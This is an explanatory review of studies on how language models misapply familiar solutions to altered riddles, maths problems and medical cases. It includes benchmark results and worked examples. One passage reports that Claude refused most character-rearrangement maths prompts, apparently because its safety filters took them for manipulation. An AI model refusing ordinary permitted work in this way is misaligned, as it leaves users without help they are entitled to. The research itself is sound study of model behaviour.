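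The prompt explained how to undo every disguise except "not not", which needs no explanation. The researchers report these average drops in accuracy over the 13 disguises:

| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus (Anthropic) | 52%, mainly because it refused to answer |
| Nemotron-7B (Nvidia) | 53% |

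Claude refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging characters, so its result has little to do with mathematics. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified those prompts as attempts at manipulation.

For the other models, the results for each disguise are more informative than the average. All the models did fairly well with changed vocabulary, which makes a problem look strange but leaves it readable. Scores fell heavily when the disguise broke up words. Qwen3-30B got nothing right when two problems alternated character by character. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text wound along rows but 65% when it wound along columns. Separating the letters of a word splits its usual tokens into fragments that rarely appeared in training.

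Golikov and colleagues conclude that the weaker models' reasoning depends too closely on standard presentation. Their results fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that many of these models could not work out what the question was. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens per problem when the text ran around a rectangle, and solved none of those problems. A model that cannot work out the question has no chance to recognise it as a familiar problem. The changes of vocabulary test recognition better, and they hurt performance much less.

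### Borrowed ideas in AI proofs

School problems have known solutions, so a model that recasts one may be reusing a method it has seen many times. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released AI-written proofs that settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics. These problems had no complete solution to copy, but a model could still have solved them by adapting an idea from elsewhere.

Two of the best-known results concern linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan when every limit on it is a linear inequality. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make. The limits form the flat sides of a polyhedron, usually in many dimensions, and the best plan lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, a standard way of finding that corner, moves from corner to corner along the edges, so its speed depends partly on how many edges may separate two corners.

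Warren Hirsch conjectured in the 1950s that any two corners of a polyhedron with *n* sides in *d* dimensions are joined by a path of at most *n* − *d* edges. A cube has 6 sides in 3 dimensions, and its opposite corners are 3 edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but this left open the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the number of edges is always below some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove the weaker conjecture. In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it is false, along with an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the length of the numbers involved.

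Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepts the disproof because Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line, has certified it. That check does not show whether the disproof adapts a known construction. Huiberts says she has not looked at the proof, and she offers no view on where its ideas came from.

Huiberts warns against treating the simplified simplex method in the disproof as if it were real simplex software. The disproof rules out a simplex method that is always fast, but only if the method visits exact corners and nothing else. Practical software breaks that condition, for example by slightly shifting the limits, and she and her colleagues had already shown that a simplex method that does this runs in polynomial time. The disproof therefore doesn't show that real simplex programs must sometimes be slow.

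Another of OpenAI's proofs concerns how many colours it takes to colour every point of an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that at least four colours are needed and that seven are enough. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that at least five are needed by building a network of 1,581 points that cannot be coloured this way with four. OpenAI's proof shows that at least six are needed. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, writes that he at first wrongly assumed the AI had searched cleverly for a larger network.

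The proof goes through a special class of colourings. A colouring is measurable if, roughly speaking, the points of each colour form a region with a well-defined area. Kenneth Falconer had already shown that a measurable colouring needs at least five colours. But some colourings are too irregular to have areas at all, so a theorem about measurable ones does not cover every case. The new proof uses a looser notion, "weak measurable" colourings, and has two steps:

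1. If the plane has any valid colouring with five colours, it also has a weak measurable one.
2. No weak measurable colouring with five colours exists.

Together they rule out every colouring with five colours. The second step alone would answer an easier question, but the first makes the recasting a sound reduction by proving that the general problem can be replaced with the special one. Gasarch points out that mathematicians had already studied measurable colourings, but that using the weak kind to reach a conclusion about all colourings is new. On his account, then, the AI carried over a known idea and supplied the missing proof that it applied.

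Lean has checked this proof as well. It accepts the use of a theorem only after someone has proved that all the theorem's conditions hold, so it rejects a mistaken substitution. A model that works with Lean can therefore try borrowed methods freely and discard those that fail. The finished proof does not show how many it tried. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that the AI behind OpenAI's October release, which included the colouring proof, solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received. The published proofs include only the successes, so they cannot show how often a borrowed idea failed.

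## Well-known puzzles with one detail changed

To measure how often models fail by borrowing a familiar solution, researchers need problems where that solution is wrong, and one easy way to make them is to edit famous puzzles. For *The Riddle Riddle*, a team at Princeton took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The usual answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay.

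The two versions are a matched pair, meaning nearly identical prompts that differ in one fact, which changes the correct answer. If a model solves the original but not the altered version, the topic and vocabulary can't explain the failure, because they are almost the same in both.

In another pair, someone trapped in a room must choose between three doors, which lead to a fire, an assassin and a lion that hasn't eaten for three years. The lion is the safest choice because it must have starved to death. In the altered version, the first door leads to an empty room and the lion last ate three days ago. The empty room is now the safest choice, so a solver who still chooses the lion has answered the familiar puzzle instead of the one given.

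### Riddles with the trick removed

The researchers gave all 60 riddles to nine models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. A language model graded the answers, and its grades closely matched those of a person who checked 240 of them. The researchers also recruited 100 adults, who each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit.

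| | Original riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly | Looked for a trick in the originals | Looked for a trick in the altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

Looking for a trick means relying on wordplay, a double meaning or another departure from the plain sense of the text. The models did this less often when a riddle was altered to remove the trick, so the change had some effect. But they still did it about half the time, and 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles involved a trick. People tended to make the opposite mistake, though less consistently. In 57.6% of their wrong answers to the original riddles, they took the riddle literally.

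Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for the people, so a single score for both kinds of riddle would not have shown the difference.

The comparison favours people more than it appears to. The researchers dropped eight of the 600 human answers because the person already knew the riddle, which suggests that the riddles were new to nearly everyone else. Someone who has never heard the cowboy riddle has no remembered answer to misapply. Luchins's subjects made such errors only after practising a method, so a fairer experiment would teach people the 30 original riddles first and then test them on the altered versions. The results are good evidence that models make this mistake, but weaker evidence that people who know the riddles would avoid it.

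### Which riddles the models remembered

To find out which riddles the models had memorised, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and told it to continue word for word. In a pilot, shorter openings often didn't identify the riddle, while longer ones left little to complete except a stock question such as "How is that possible?" All nine models could finish a well-known riddle about an echo almost exactly, but there were other riddles that none of them could finish.

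The researchers then compared how well a model remembered a riddle with how often it answered each version correctly. When recall was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much recall typically varied), the odds of a right answer were 1.43 times as high on the original but 0.76 times as high on the altered version. A model that had a 50% chance of answering each version correctly would then have about a 59% chance on the original and about a 43% chance on the altered version.

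The opposite directions matter because a more capable model or an easier riddle should raise accuracy on both versions. Memory of the original helps when the remembered answer is right and hurts when it is wrong.

| Model | Originals recalled almost word for word | Originals answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
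| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the original riddles and the worst on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles but answered 86% of the altered ones correctly, so a model can remember a riddle without repeating its original answer. The researchers estimate that Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered riddles, compared with 78% for Claude Opus 4.6. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, average accuracy on the altered riddles would be about 46%.

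Exact recall cannot explain all the errors either. Qwen3.5 could reproduce only one of the 30 riddles almost word for word, yet it got about half of the altered ones wrong. It may have memorized the answers without the exact wording, since it produced close paraphrases of many riddles. It may also have learned more generally that questions ending in "How is that possible?" have a trick. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

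### How far to trust the riddle results

The researchers left reasoning mode off for all nine models, in Qwen's case because its long answers kept exceeding a time limit. They also asked for only a one-sentence explanation, so the models had little room to identify a changed detail and revise their answers. The 50.7% figure therefore measures something close to the models' immediate answers, whereas the people could take as long as they liked.

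Some of the altered riddles also have more than one good answer. A cowboy who leaves on Monday could still be riding a horse called Sunday, and the researchers accepted this answer in their main scoring. The explanation is needlessly elaborate but valid, because the riddle asks only how the events are possible. The published percentages imply that about 5% of the models' answers to altered riddles used a trick like this and still counted as correct. When the researchers accepted only one answer per riddle, all nine models still did worse on the altered versions than on the originals.

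A few pairs don't work as intended. For five of the 30 originals, the answer key gives a literal answer, so there was no trick to remove. One of these describes something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't a cat, and the answer is a kitten. Another riddle mentions a railway crossing and asks the solver to "spell that" without any Rs. The solver is supposed to spell the word "that". The altered version forbids Ts instead, and the official answer is that this is impossible because "that" contains a T, so it still depends on the original wordplay. These flaws make the results less clear, but they affect too few pairs to produce a gap of 34 percentage points.

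### A famous paradox with a trivial question

The riddle experiment leaves open whether models would do better if they could reason at length. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave reasoning models questions that resemble famous paradoxes but have trivial answers. One is based on the birthday paradox, the surprising fact that in a group of only 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. The chance that at least two of them do is

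1 − (364/365 × 363/365 × … × 343/365) ≈ 0.507

In the researchers' version of the birthday problem, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two of the *n* people in a room share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, because the text mentions one room. The usual calculation gives 23, the number of people. Google DeepMind put a question of this kind on a recruitment page in February 2025 to screen out applicants using language models.

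The models often began by naming a familiar puzzle, as in "This problem resembles the Birthday Paradox", and then tried to apply its complicated solution. These statements are evidence that the models treated the problem as a familiar one, whereas wrong answers alone could have come from careless arithmetic or a misread word.

People rarely state a probability about birthdays and then ask for the number of rooms, so a reader might reasonably suspect a misprint for "how many people". Some of the wrong answers could be attempts to correct this supposed mistake.

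The researchers also added up to seven irrelevant sentences containing mathematical puzzles. Similar sentences lowered accuracy in a separate test of plain questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4 answered almost all of those questions correctly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. With five irrelevant sentences, DeepSeek-R1 got about 70% right in its shortest answers and 30% in its longest.

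On the paradox questions, by contrast, irrelevant sentences tended to help when the researchers controlled how much the models reasoned. The effect was clearest for OpenAI's o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 focused on the actual question instead of trying a complicated solution. If so, adding irrelevant text to a prompt can improve the answer by hiding a misleading cue.

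This explanation is plausible, but it is based only on o3's scores because the researchers could not read its reasoning. A prompt full of unrelated puzzles might instead have led o3 to treat much of the text as irrelevant. Adding irrelevant sentences that leave the paradox easy to recognise could help distinguish between the two explanations.

### When more reasoning makes things worse

Gema and colleagues compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In one set-up, they gave Claude and DeepSeek models token budgets ranging upward from zero, and ran o3 at its low, medium and high settings. In the other, they let each model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. In both set-ups, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate on the paradox questions as their reasoning grew longer. When o3 chose its own length, its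 accuracy stayed fairly stable.

The ranking alone would not show that long reasoning causes errors, because a model that has already made an error may keep writing when its calculation isn't working. Setting a budget beforehand is a better test, although the models followed their budgets only loosely. Accuracy fell under both methods, which makes it more likely that the extra reasoning caused some of the errors.

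A longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to detect that a template does not fit, but also more room to develop the wrong solution. On the fruit questions, the researchers saw the models' reasoning turn to the simple answer partway through and then return to the irrelevant mathematics. Accuracy did not decline with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, so the harm seems to depend on a prompt that contains tempting but useless material. This finding covers only models from the first half of 2025.

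In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested more recent models from eight companies, each with and without a written chain of thought. The models made four attempts at each of 50 probability exercises from a university textbook and 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. Average accuracy was 96% on the textbook exercises and 59% on the misleading problems, where GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored highest, at 84%. Reasoning made little difference on the textbook exercises but usually helped a good deal on the misleading problems, with Mistral Large 3 as the exception.

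The two sets contain different problems, so the difference between 96% and 59% can't be attributed to substitution alone. The misleading problems may be harder, even though many of them need only elementary methods. *The Riddle Riddle* avoids this issue by comparing two versions of the same riddle.

### Disguised classics and the golden sheep

Avena and colleagues made a similar comparison with classic probability paradoxes, but they changed the story and kept the mathematics. The models were nearly perfect on the familiar versions, except for Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears in every group reverses when the groups are combined. On the disguised versions, accuracy fell by more than 20% on average, and models without reasoning generally did worst.

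Like most of Gick and Holyoak's students, these models had a suitable method but failed to use it. The size of the drop is uncertain. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite its disguise, so a better disguise might have produced a larger drop. But an unfamiliar story can be harder to follow, which would lower accuracy even in a solver that never relied on recognition.

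One of their problems is a hard variant of the Monty Hall problem. One door hides a car, and the other two each hide a sheep. One of the sheep belongs to a billionaire who would pay a great deal to have it back, so the contestant wants this "golden sheep" more than the car. The host knows where the car is but cannot tell the sheep apart. After the contestant chooses a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both remaining doors do. The sheep he reveals is the ordinary one, and he then lets the contestant switch doors.

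The contestant should stay. In the classic problem, the host never reveals the prize that the contestant wants, but here he could have done so. Suppose people play the game 300 times:

- In about 100 games, the contestant's first choice is the golden sheep, and the host always shows the ordinary one.
- In about 100 games, the first choice is the car, and the host shows the ordinary sheep in about 50 of them.
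- In about 100 games, the first choice is the ordinary sheep, so the host has to reveal the golden one.

The host therefore shows the ordinary sheep in about 150 games, and staying wins 100 of those, or two-thirds. Several models nevertheless recommended switching. Avena and colleagues don't report how many, so this example can't be used to estimate how common the error is.

The disguised paradoxes and the golden sheep are useful together because a model that chooses its method by resemblance will tend to fail on both. The disguised paradoxes remove the surface cues but leave the usual method valid, while the golden sheep keeps the doors, the host and the offer to switch but makes the usual answer wrong.

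The researchers also tested whether someone else's mistake could mislead the models. Adding a wrong answer to each problem as the user's opinion reduced accuracy by 11% relative to the earlier results, and adding a faulty argument that the researchers had written reduced it by 7%. When they used a faulty argument that another model had produced, accuracy fell by 34%, and models with reasoning had no clear advantage. A model's fluent explanation for a substitution can evidently mislead other models, which is a problem for anyone who plans to use one model to check another.

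### Trick questions in late 2026

These experiments used models that have since been replaced. More recent results come from SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, designed to be easy for ordinary people and hard for models. Its makers reported in their introduction to the test that nine people averaged 83.7%, higher than every model tested, including Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%. By September 2026, two newer models had passed the human average.

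In November 2025, the SimpleBench leaderboard still had people ahead by a comfortable margin. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 76.4%, while GPT-5 scored 56.7% and o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 41.7%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's record of the leaderboard on 8 September 2026, lists these scores:

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest human score | 95.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
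| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Average of nine people | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |

Each model's score is its average accuracy over five runs. Since every question has six options, guessing would give about 17%.

The human average is imprecise. It comes from nine native English speakers with at least secondary-school mathematics, who each answered 25 randomly chosen questions. With 225 answers in total, the average has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, even ignoring differences between the participants. Claude Fable 5.1 scored less than 3 points above that average. Its score is good evidence that the best models are now about as accurate as these nine people, but not that they are better than people in general. The highest human score was still well above any model's.

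The score also doesn't measure how often models make substitutions. According to Tabbit, only about a quarter of the questions depend on misleading language. The rest mostly concern space, time and social situations, where a model can fail because it loses track of an object rather than because it recalls the wrong puzzle. And since SimpleBench has no matched pairs, the total doesn't show whether a model would change its answer if the decisive detail changed.

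The test also encourages solvers to be careful. The nine people knew that the questions might contain traps, and they had about three minutes for each. According to *SimpleBench*, a description of the test by the AI research group Epoch AI, the standard prompt tells models that they are experts who always choose the most realistic answer. Most people who ask a chatbot an unusual question don't give it this kind of instruction.

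Even so, the rise from 41.7% to 86.6% is large. The 50.7% on altered riddles is not a reliable estimate of how the best current models would do, especially since the models tested could not use their reasoning modes. Giving the same 60 riddles to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, with reasoning on and off, would test this directly.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of easy questions that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, comes closer to this because it includes variations of the same question. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 prompts in families of four. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and related prompt. The best result on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam'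 Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

A fall of this size could happen without any special weakness for variations, because four independent tries, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only about 89% of the time. Most of the remaining errors also have little to do with familiar solutions. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception, on tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture.

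## Problems in mathematics and medicine where the usual method no longer fits

Altering a riddle usually makes it easier, but altering a mathematics problem tends to make it harder, because once the usual method no longer works, the problem often needs a cleverer method. A model may then fail either because it kept to the old method or because it could not find a new one. In medicine, a changed detail can make the usual diagnosis less likely without ruling it out, so it is harder to be sure that an answer is wrong.

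Most earlier tests in mathematics changed only the numbers in known problems, but *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) went further. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard alteration of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, the set of competition problems that Yasunaga and colleagues also used. Both versions had to stay close to the original wording but have a different answer, so a model that repeated a stored answer would always be wrong. A second annotator checked each answer.

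### Ten people at a round table

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. How likely is it that the three were sitting next to one another? There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of those groups sit in a row, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is

10/120 = 1/12

In the hard alteration, the three people present in a specific order. The question is now how likely it is that the first and second presenters were neighbours and that the second and third were neighbours too. The second presenter therefore has to be the person in the middle. When three people sit in a row, the one in the middle is equally likely to present first, second or third, so the answer is

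1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36

Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted that the order mattered and that both pairs had to be neighbours, and it correctly concluded that all three people must be sitting in a row. But it then gave the answer 1/12. The original method works only if every order of the three people counts as a success. That isn't true here, so the model substituted the familiar problem for the one it was given.

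The researchers gave Claude this problem 20 times, and it answered correctly ten times. Three of the ten wrong answers came from this mistake. The other seven had other causes, even though the researchers chose this example to illustrate substitution.

In their other worked example, the original problem asks for every whole number *n* that satisfies an equation in which *n*²/4 and *n*/2 are rounded down. The hard alteration replaces 4 and 2 with 9 and 3 and asks only for the smallest *n*. In 5 of 20 attempts, OpenAI's o1-mini correctly worked out that 10 and 13 both satisfy the new equation, but gave both as its answer. It was right in the other 15. In the wrong attempts, the model had adapted the method to the new equation but answered as if the problem still asked for every solution. It is doubtful that this alteration makes the old method invalid, because the original solution treats even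 and odd numbers separately, and the same idea works on the new equation with three cases instead of two.

All 18 models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard alterations than on the originals. The table shows six of them. Its last column gives the number of wrong answers to hard alterations that would have been correct for the original problem.

| Model | Original | Simple alteration | Hard alteration | Wrong answers that match the original |
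|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |

The paper's summary reports drops of 16.5 percentage points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, measured from their scores on the simple alterations. Those scores are a better baseline than scores on the original problems, which a model may have seen in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found strong signs of such exposure in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Given only the first 80% of each question in a well-known subset of MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached the right answer 63.8% of the time.

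Simple alterations can expose this kind of memory. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 32% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 7% of their simple alterations. On test-set problems, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple alterations. MetaMath had apparently memorised many solutions without learning methods that worked on new numbers. The strongest models did almost as well on the simple alterations as on the originals, so verbatim memorisation cannot explain their difficulty with the hard alterations.

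### How much of the fall is difficulty

The main objection to *MATH-Perturb* is that its hard alterations are more difficult than the original problems. The annotators had instructions to write problems that needed "harder problem-solving skills". They raised the degree of polynomials, chose numbers too large for a solver to try every case, or removed a symmetry that had simplified the original. These changes would lower the score even of a solver who had never seen the original and had no habit to overcome.

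Other researchers have treated the two versions as unequal in difficulty. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) used them to test a method for predicting how likely a model is to solve a problem. The paper assumed that the method should give the hard version a lower likelihood, which it usually did. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also observes that the hard alterations make the problems somewhat more complex.

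Making problems harder can lower scores by this much. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder, and models lost an average of 21.7% of their original scores on the new versions. By the same measure, o1-mini lost about 17% between the simple and hard alterations in *MATH-Perturb*. The two tests used different models, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a fall of this size is not enough to show substitution.

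Huang and colleagues also read some of the wrong solutions to hard alterations in cases where the model had solved the original problem or the simple alteration. They estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of these errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They inspected 20 errors, apparently for each model, which would mean 8 cases and 5 cases. With samples that small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61% for o1-mini and from 11% to 47% for Claude. These ranges overlap too much to show which model was more prone to the mistake.

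If the samples were typical of the 56 problems of this type for o1-mini and the 115 for Claude, memorised methods led o1-mini to fail about 22 of the 279 hard alterations (8%) and Claude about 29 (10%). That would explain about half of each model's fall from the simple to the hard alterations, and difficulty and ordinary mistakes would explain the rest. o1-mini, the stronger model, had a larger share of errors from memorised methods mainly because it made fewer errors of other kinds.

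The last column of the table provides a rough check that does not require anyone to interpret a solution. About 15% of o1-mini's wrong answers and 8% of Claude's matched the answers to the original problems. Some of these matches may be coincidences, but the count also misses most cases in which a model applies the old method to new numbers, because this usually produces a new wrong answer. The researchers inspected the responses and found only one case of a model, a small one from Google, repeating its solution to the original problem word for word.

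Easy problems answer the objection better. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) altered conditions in elementary school-level questions, and leading models' scores fell by more than half. Adding instructions and worked examples did not solve the problem. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025), which reused the written questions, describes them as edits to 158 Chinese questions in arithmetic, logic, optimisation and common sense. Such questions are unlikely to have been too hard for models that did well on competition mathematics. However, some of the errors may have occurred because models took the altered condition for a misprint and tried to correct it, and the test's creators acknowledge that a remedy should not make models intolerant of real typing errors.

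*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) estimated how much a model's written reasoning relied on memorisation. On ordinary versions of its tasks, right answers had a higher average memorisation score than wrong ones (0.392 against 0.356). On rarer versions, wrong answers had the higher average (0.468 against 0.443). The differences are small, but they fit the results for remembered riddles.

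The newest model in the published *MATH-Perturb* results dates from December 2024. Later models lose very little accuracy when only the wording changes. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GPT-5 scored 97.7% on 130 problems and 96.9% on 520 reworded versions. But GPT-5 lost accuracy on the harder problems in *RIDE*, although proprietary models generally lost less than open-weight ones.

*MATH-Perturb* would be a better test of substitution today than when it came out. Models that can settle open conjectures should find few of its problems difficult, so difficulty would be a less convincing explanation if they still did much worse on the hard alterations than on the simple ones. Researchers could also disguise the hard alterations so that they no longer resembled the originals, while keeping the mathematics the same. A model that did better on the disguised versions would probably have been misled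 by the resemblance.

### Showing the original solution

Huang and colleagues also tried putting the original problem and its solution in the prompt. As expected, this usually helped when the alteration was simple. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy, for example, rose from 58.4% to 83.2%. When the alteration was hard, the solution might provide useful mathematics or lead the model to copy a method that no longer works.

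| Model | Hard alterations solved without the original solution | Solved with it | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 78.5% | 78.5% | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 43.0% | 41 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.7% | 49.5% | 57 | 27 |

The researchers interpret the last column as the misleading effect of the old solution and conclude that showing that solution can make substitution worse. But models often give different answers to the same prompt. If a model solves a problem half the time, as Claude did with the round table, its answer will go from right to wrong in a quarter of repeated pairs of attempts even with the same prompt. Measuring the misleading effect would require running the unchanged prompt twice and subtracting the changes that occur anyway.

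A comparison with unrelated examples also weakens the conclusion. When the prompt instead contained a randomly chosen problem from the same subject, o1-mini solved 76.0% of the hard alterations and Claude 40.9%. Of the 15 models compared, 14 did better overall with the original problem and its solution as the example, though the old solution may well have misled models on particular problems.

### Training on a single method

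The experiments so far tested finished models, whose training outsiders cannot fully inspect. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on one method and then tested it on problems that called for another. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, usually with 1,000 program-generated training problems. Since the problems were new, the model could not have memorised their answers beforehand.

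The researchers tested three abilities: solving harder problems of a familiar type, combining two skills learned separately, and switching to a different approach. They called the last of these "transformative generalisation" and built seven pairs of problem types to test it. In one pair, the training problems ask how many words of five letters one can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts. A solver can go through the possible numbers of Cs, count the arrangements for each and add them up. The test problem asks how many words of length *n* one can make from *n* − 1 copies each of three letters. It is no longer possible to list the cases one by one, because *n* could be any number. But there are 3ⁿ words if the supply of letters is unlimited, and the only ones that use too many copies of a letter are the three that repeat a single letter throughout. The answer is therefore

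3ⁿ − 3

Training helped a great deal on the familiar problem types, but accuracy stayed near zero on most of the test problems. The only notable gain on the test problems was 10 percentage points, in a geometry pair. The model's solutions showed that it was still using the old approach there, which happened to work on the easier test problems.

In another pair, training appears to have done harm. The task is to find the rank of a matrix, a rectangular grid of numbers. The rank is the number of rows left after discarding, one at a time, each row that can be made by adding multiples of the others. The standard method, Gaussian elimination, subtracts multiples of some rows from others until as many rows as possible contain only zeros, then counts the rest. The training problems use grids of irregular numbers. The test problems use a chessboard pattern of ones and zeros, so the rows alternate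 between 1, 0, 1, 0, ... and 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Because there are only two different rows, the rank is 2 however large the grid is (unless it has only one row or column).

After training, accuracy rose by 56 percentage points on the irregular grids but fell by 30 points, from about 70%, on the chessboard grids. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit at the expense of other approaches. Each test set contained only 20 to 50 problems, so a 30-point fall represents between 6 and 15 problems. None of the other six pairs showed a comparable decline.

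This may not have been a substitution, because Gaussian elimination works on a chessboard grid. Subtracting the first row from its copies, and the second row from its copies, leaves two nonzero rows, so a model that applied its practised method correctly would have found the right answer. Sun and colleagues meant the old method either to fail on the test problems or to become very laborious, so their results mix invalid methods with inefficient ones. In a third pair, a wall across a grid leaves only ten routes from one corner to the other. Spotting the wall saves time, but ordinary counting also gives ten.

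The trained model may have stopped calculating and started guessing ranks that were common in its training problems. Sun and colleagues found some evidence of guessing in DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to ordinary rank problems. Calculation fell from about 65% of its reasoning on the smallest grids to less than 40% on the largest, while the share of guesses about the answer grew. Its calculations were, if anything, more accurate on the larger grids.

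Questions that set a new rule against familiar knowledge come closer to testing substitution. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave models trained with reinforcement learning questions whose premises contradicted what they had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model. The scores cover only trained models, so they don't show whether the training caused the weakness. *MatheMagic* (2025) invents arithmetic rules, such as converting the final result to another number base, and generates the questions at the time of the test. A model that ignores the rule will give the ordinary arithmetic answer, which makes the mistake easy to recognise.

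### One changed detail in a diagnosis

Doctors also rely on familiar patterns, but an unusual detail can show that a patient has a different illness from the one the pattern suggests. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,383 matched pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. It is named after the Einstellung effect, which Luchins demonstrated with water jars.

One pair of cases describes a 22-year-old man who smokes and has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen. Someone in his family has had a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space around it. In the original case, the man has also had one before, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the altered case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so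 the official diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. A model that diagnosed the original case correctly still answered "pneumothorax" for the altered one.

The researchers selected cases from an existing collection of patient descriptions in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally likely. A language model then replaced the details that favoured the correct diagnosis with details typical of its rival. The original and altered cases entered the test as a pair only if at least two of three models classified the altered case as pointing to the new diagnosis. Four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and found that 96.1% met all their quality criteria.

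The main measure, the bias trap rate, is the share of correctly diagnosed original cases for which the model repeated the same diagnosis on the altered version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the rate was 60.9%. The model diagnosed about 2,880 of the original cases correctly. On the altered versions of those, it repeated the old diagnosis about 1,760 times, gave the new diagnosis about 590 times, and named some other disease in the rest.

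The last column of this table, calculated from the published scores, shows how often a model that was right about the original case was also right about the altered one.

| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Bias trap rate | Altered case right, given that the original was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% | 29% |
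| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% | 29% |
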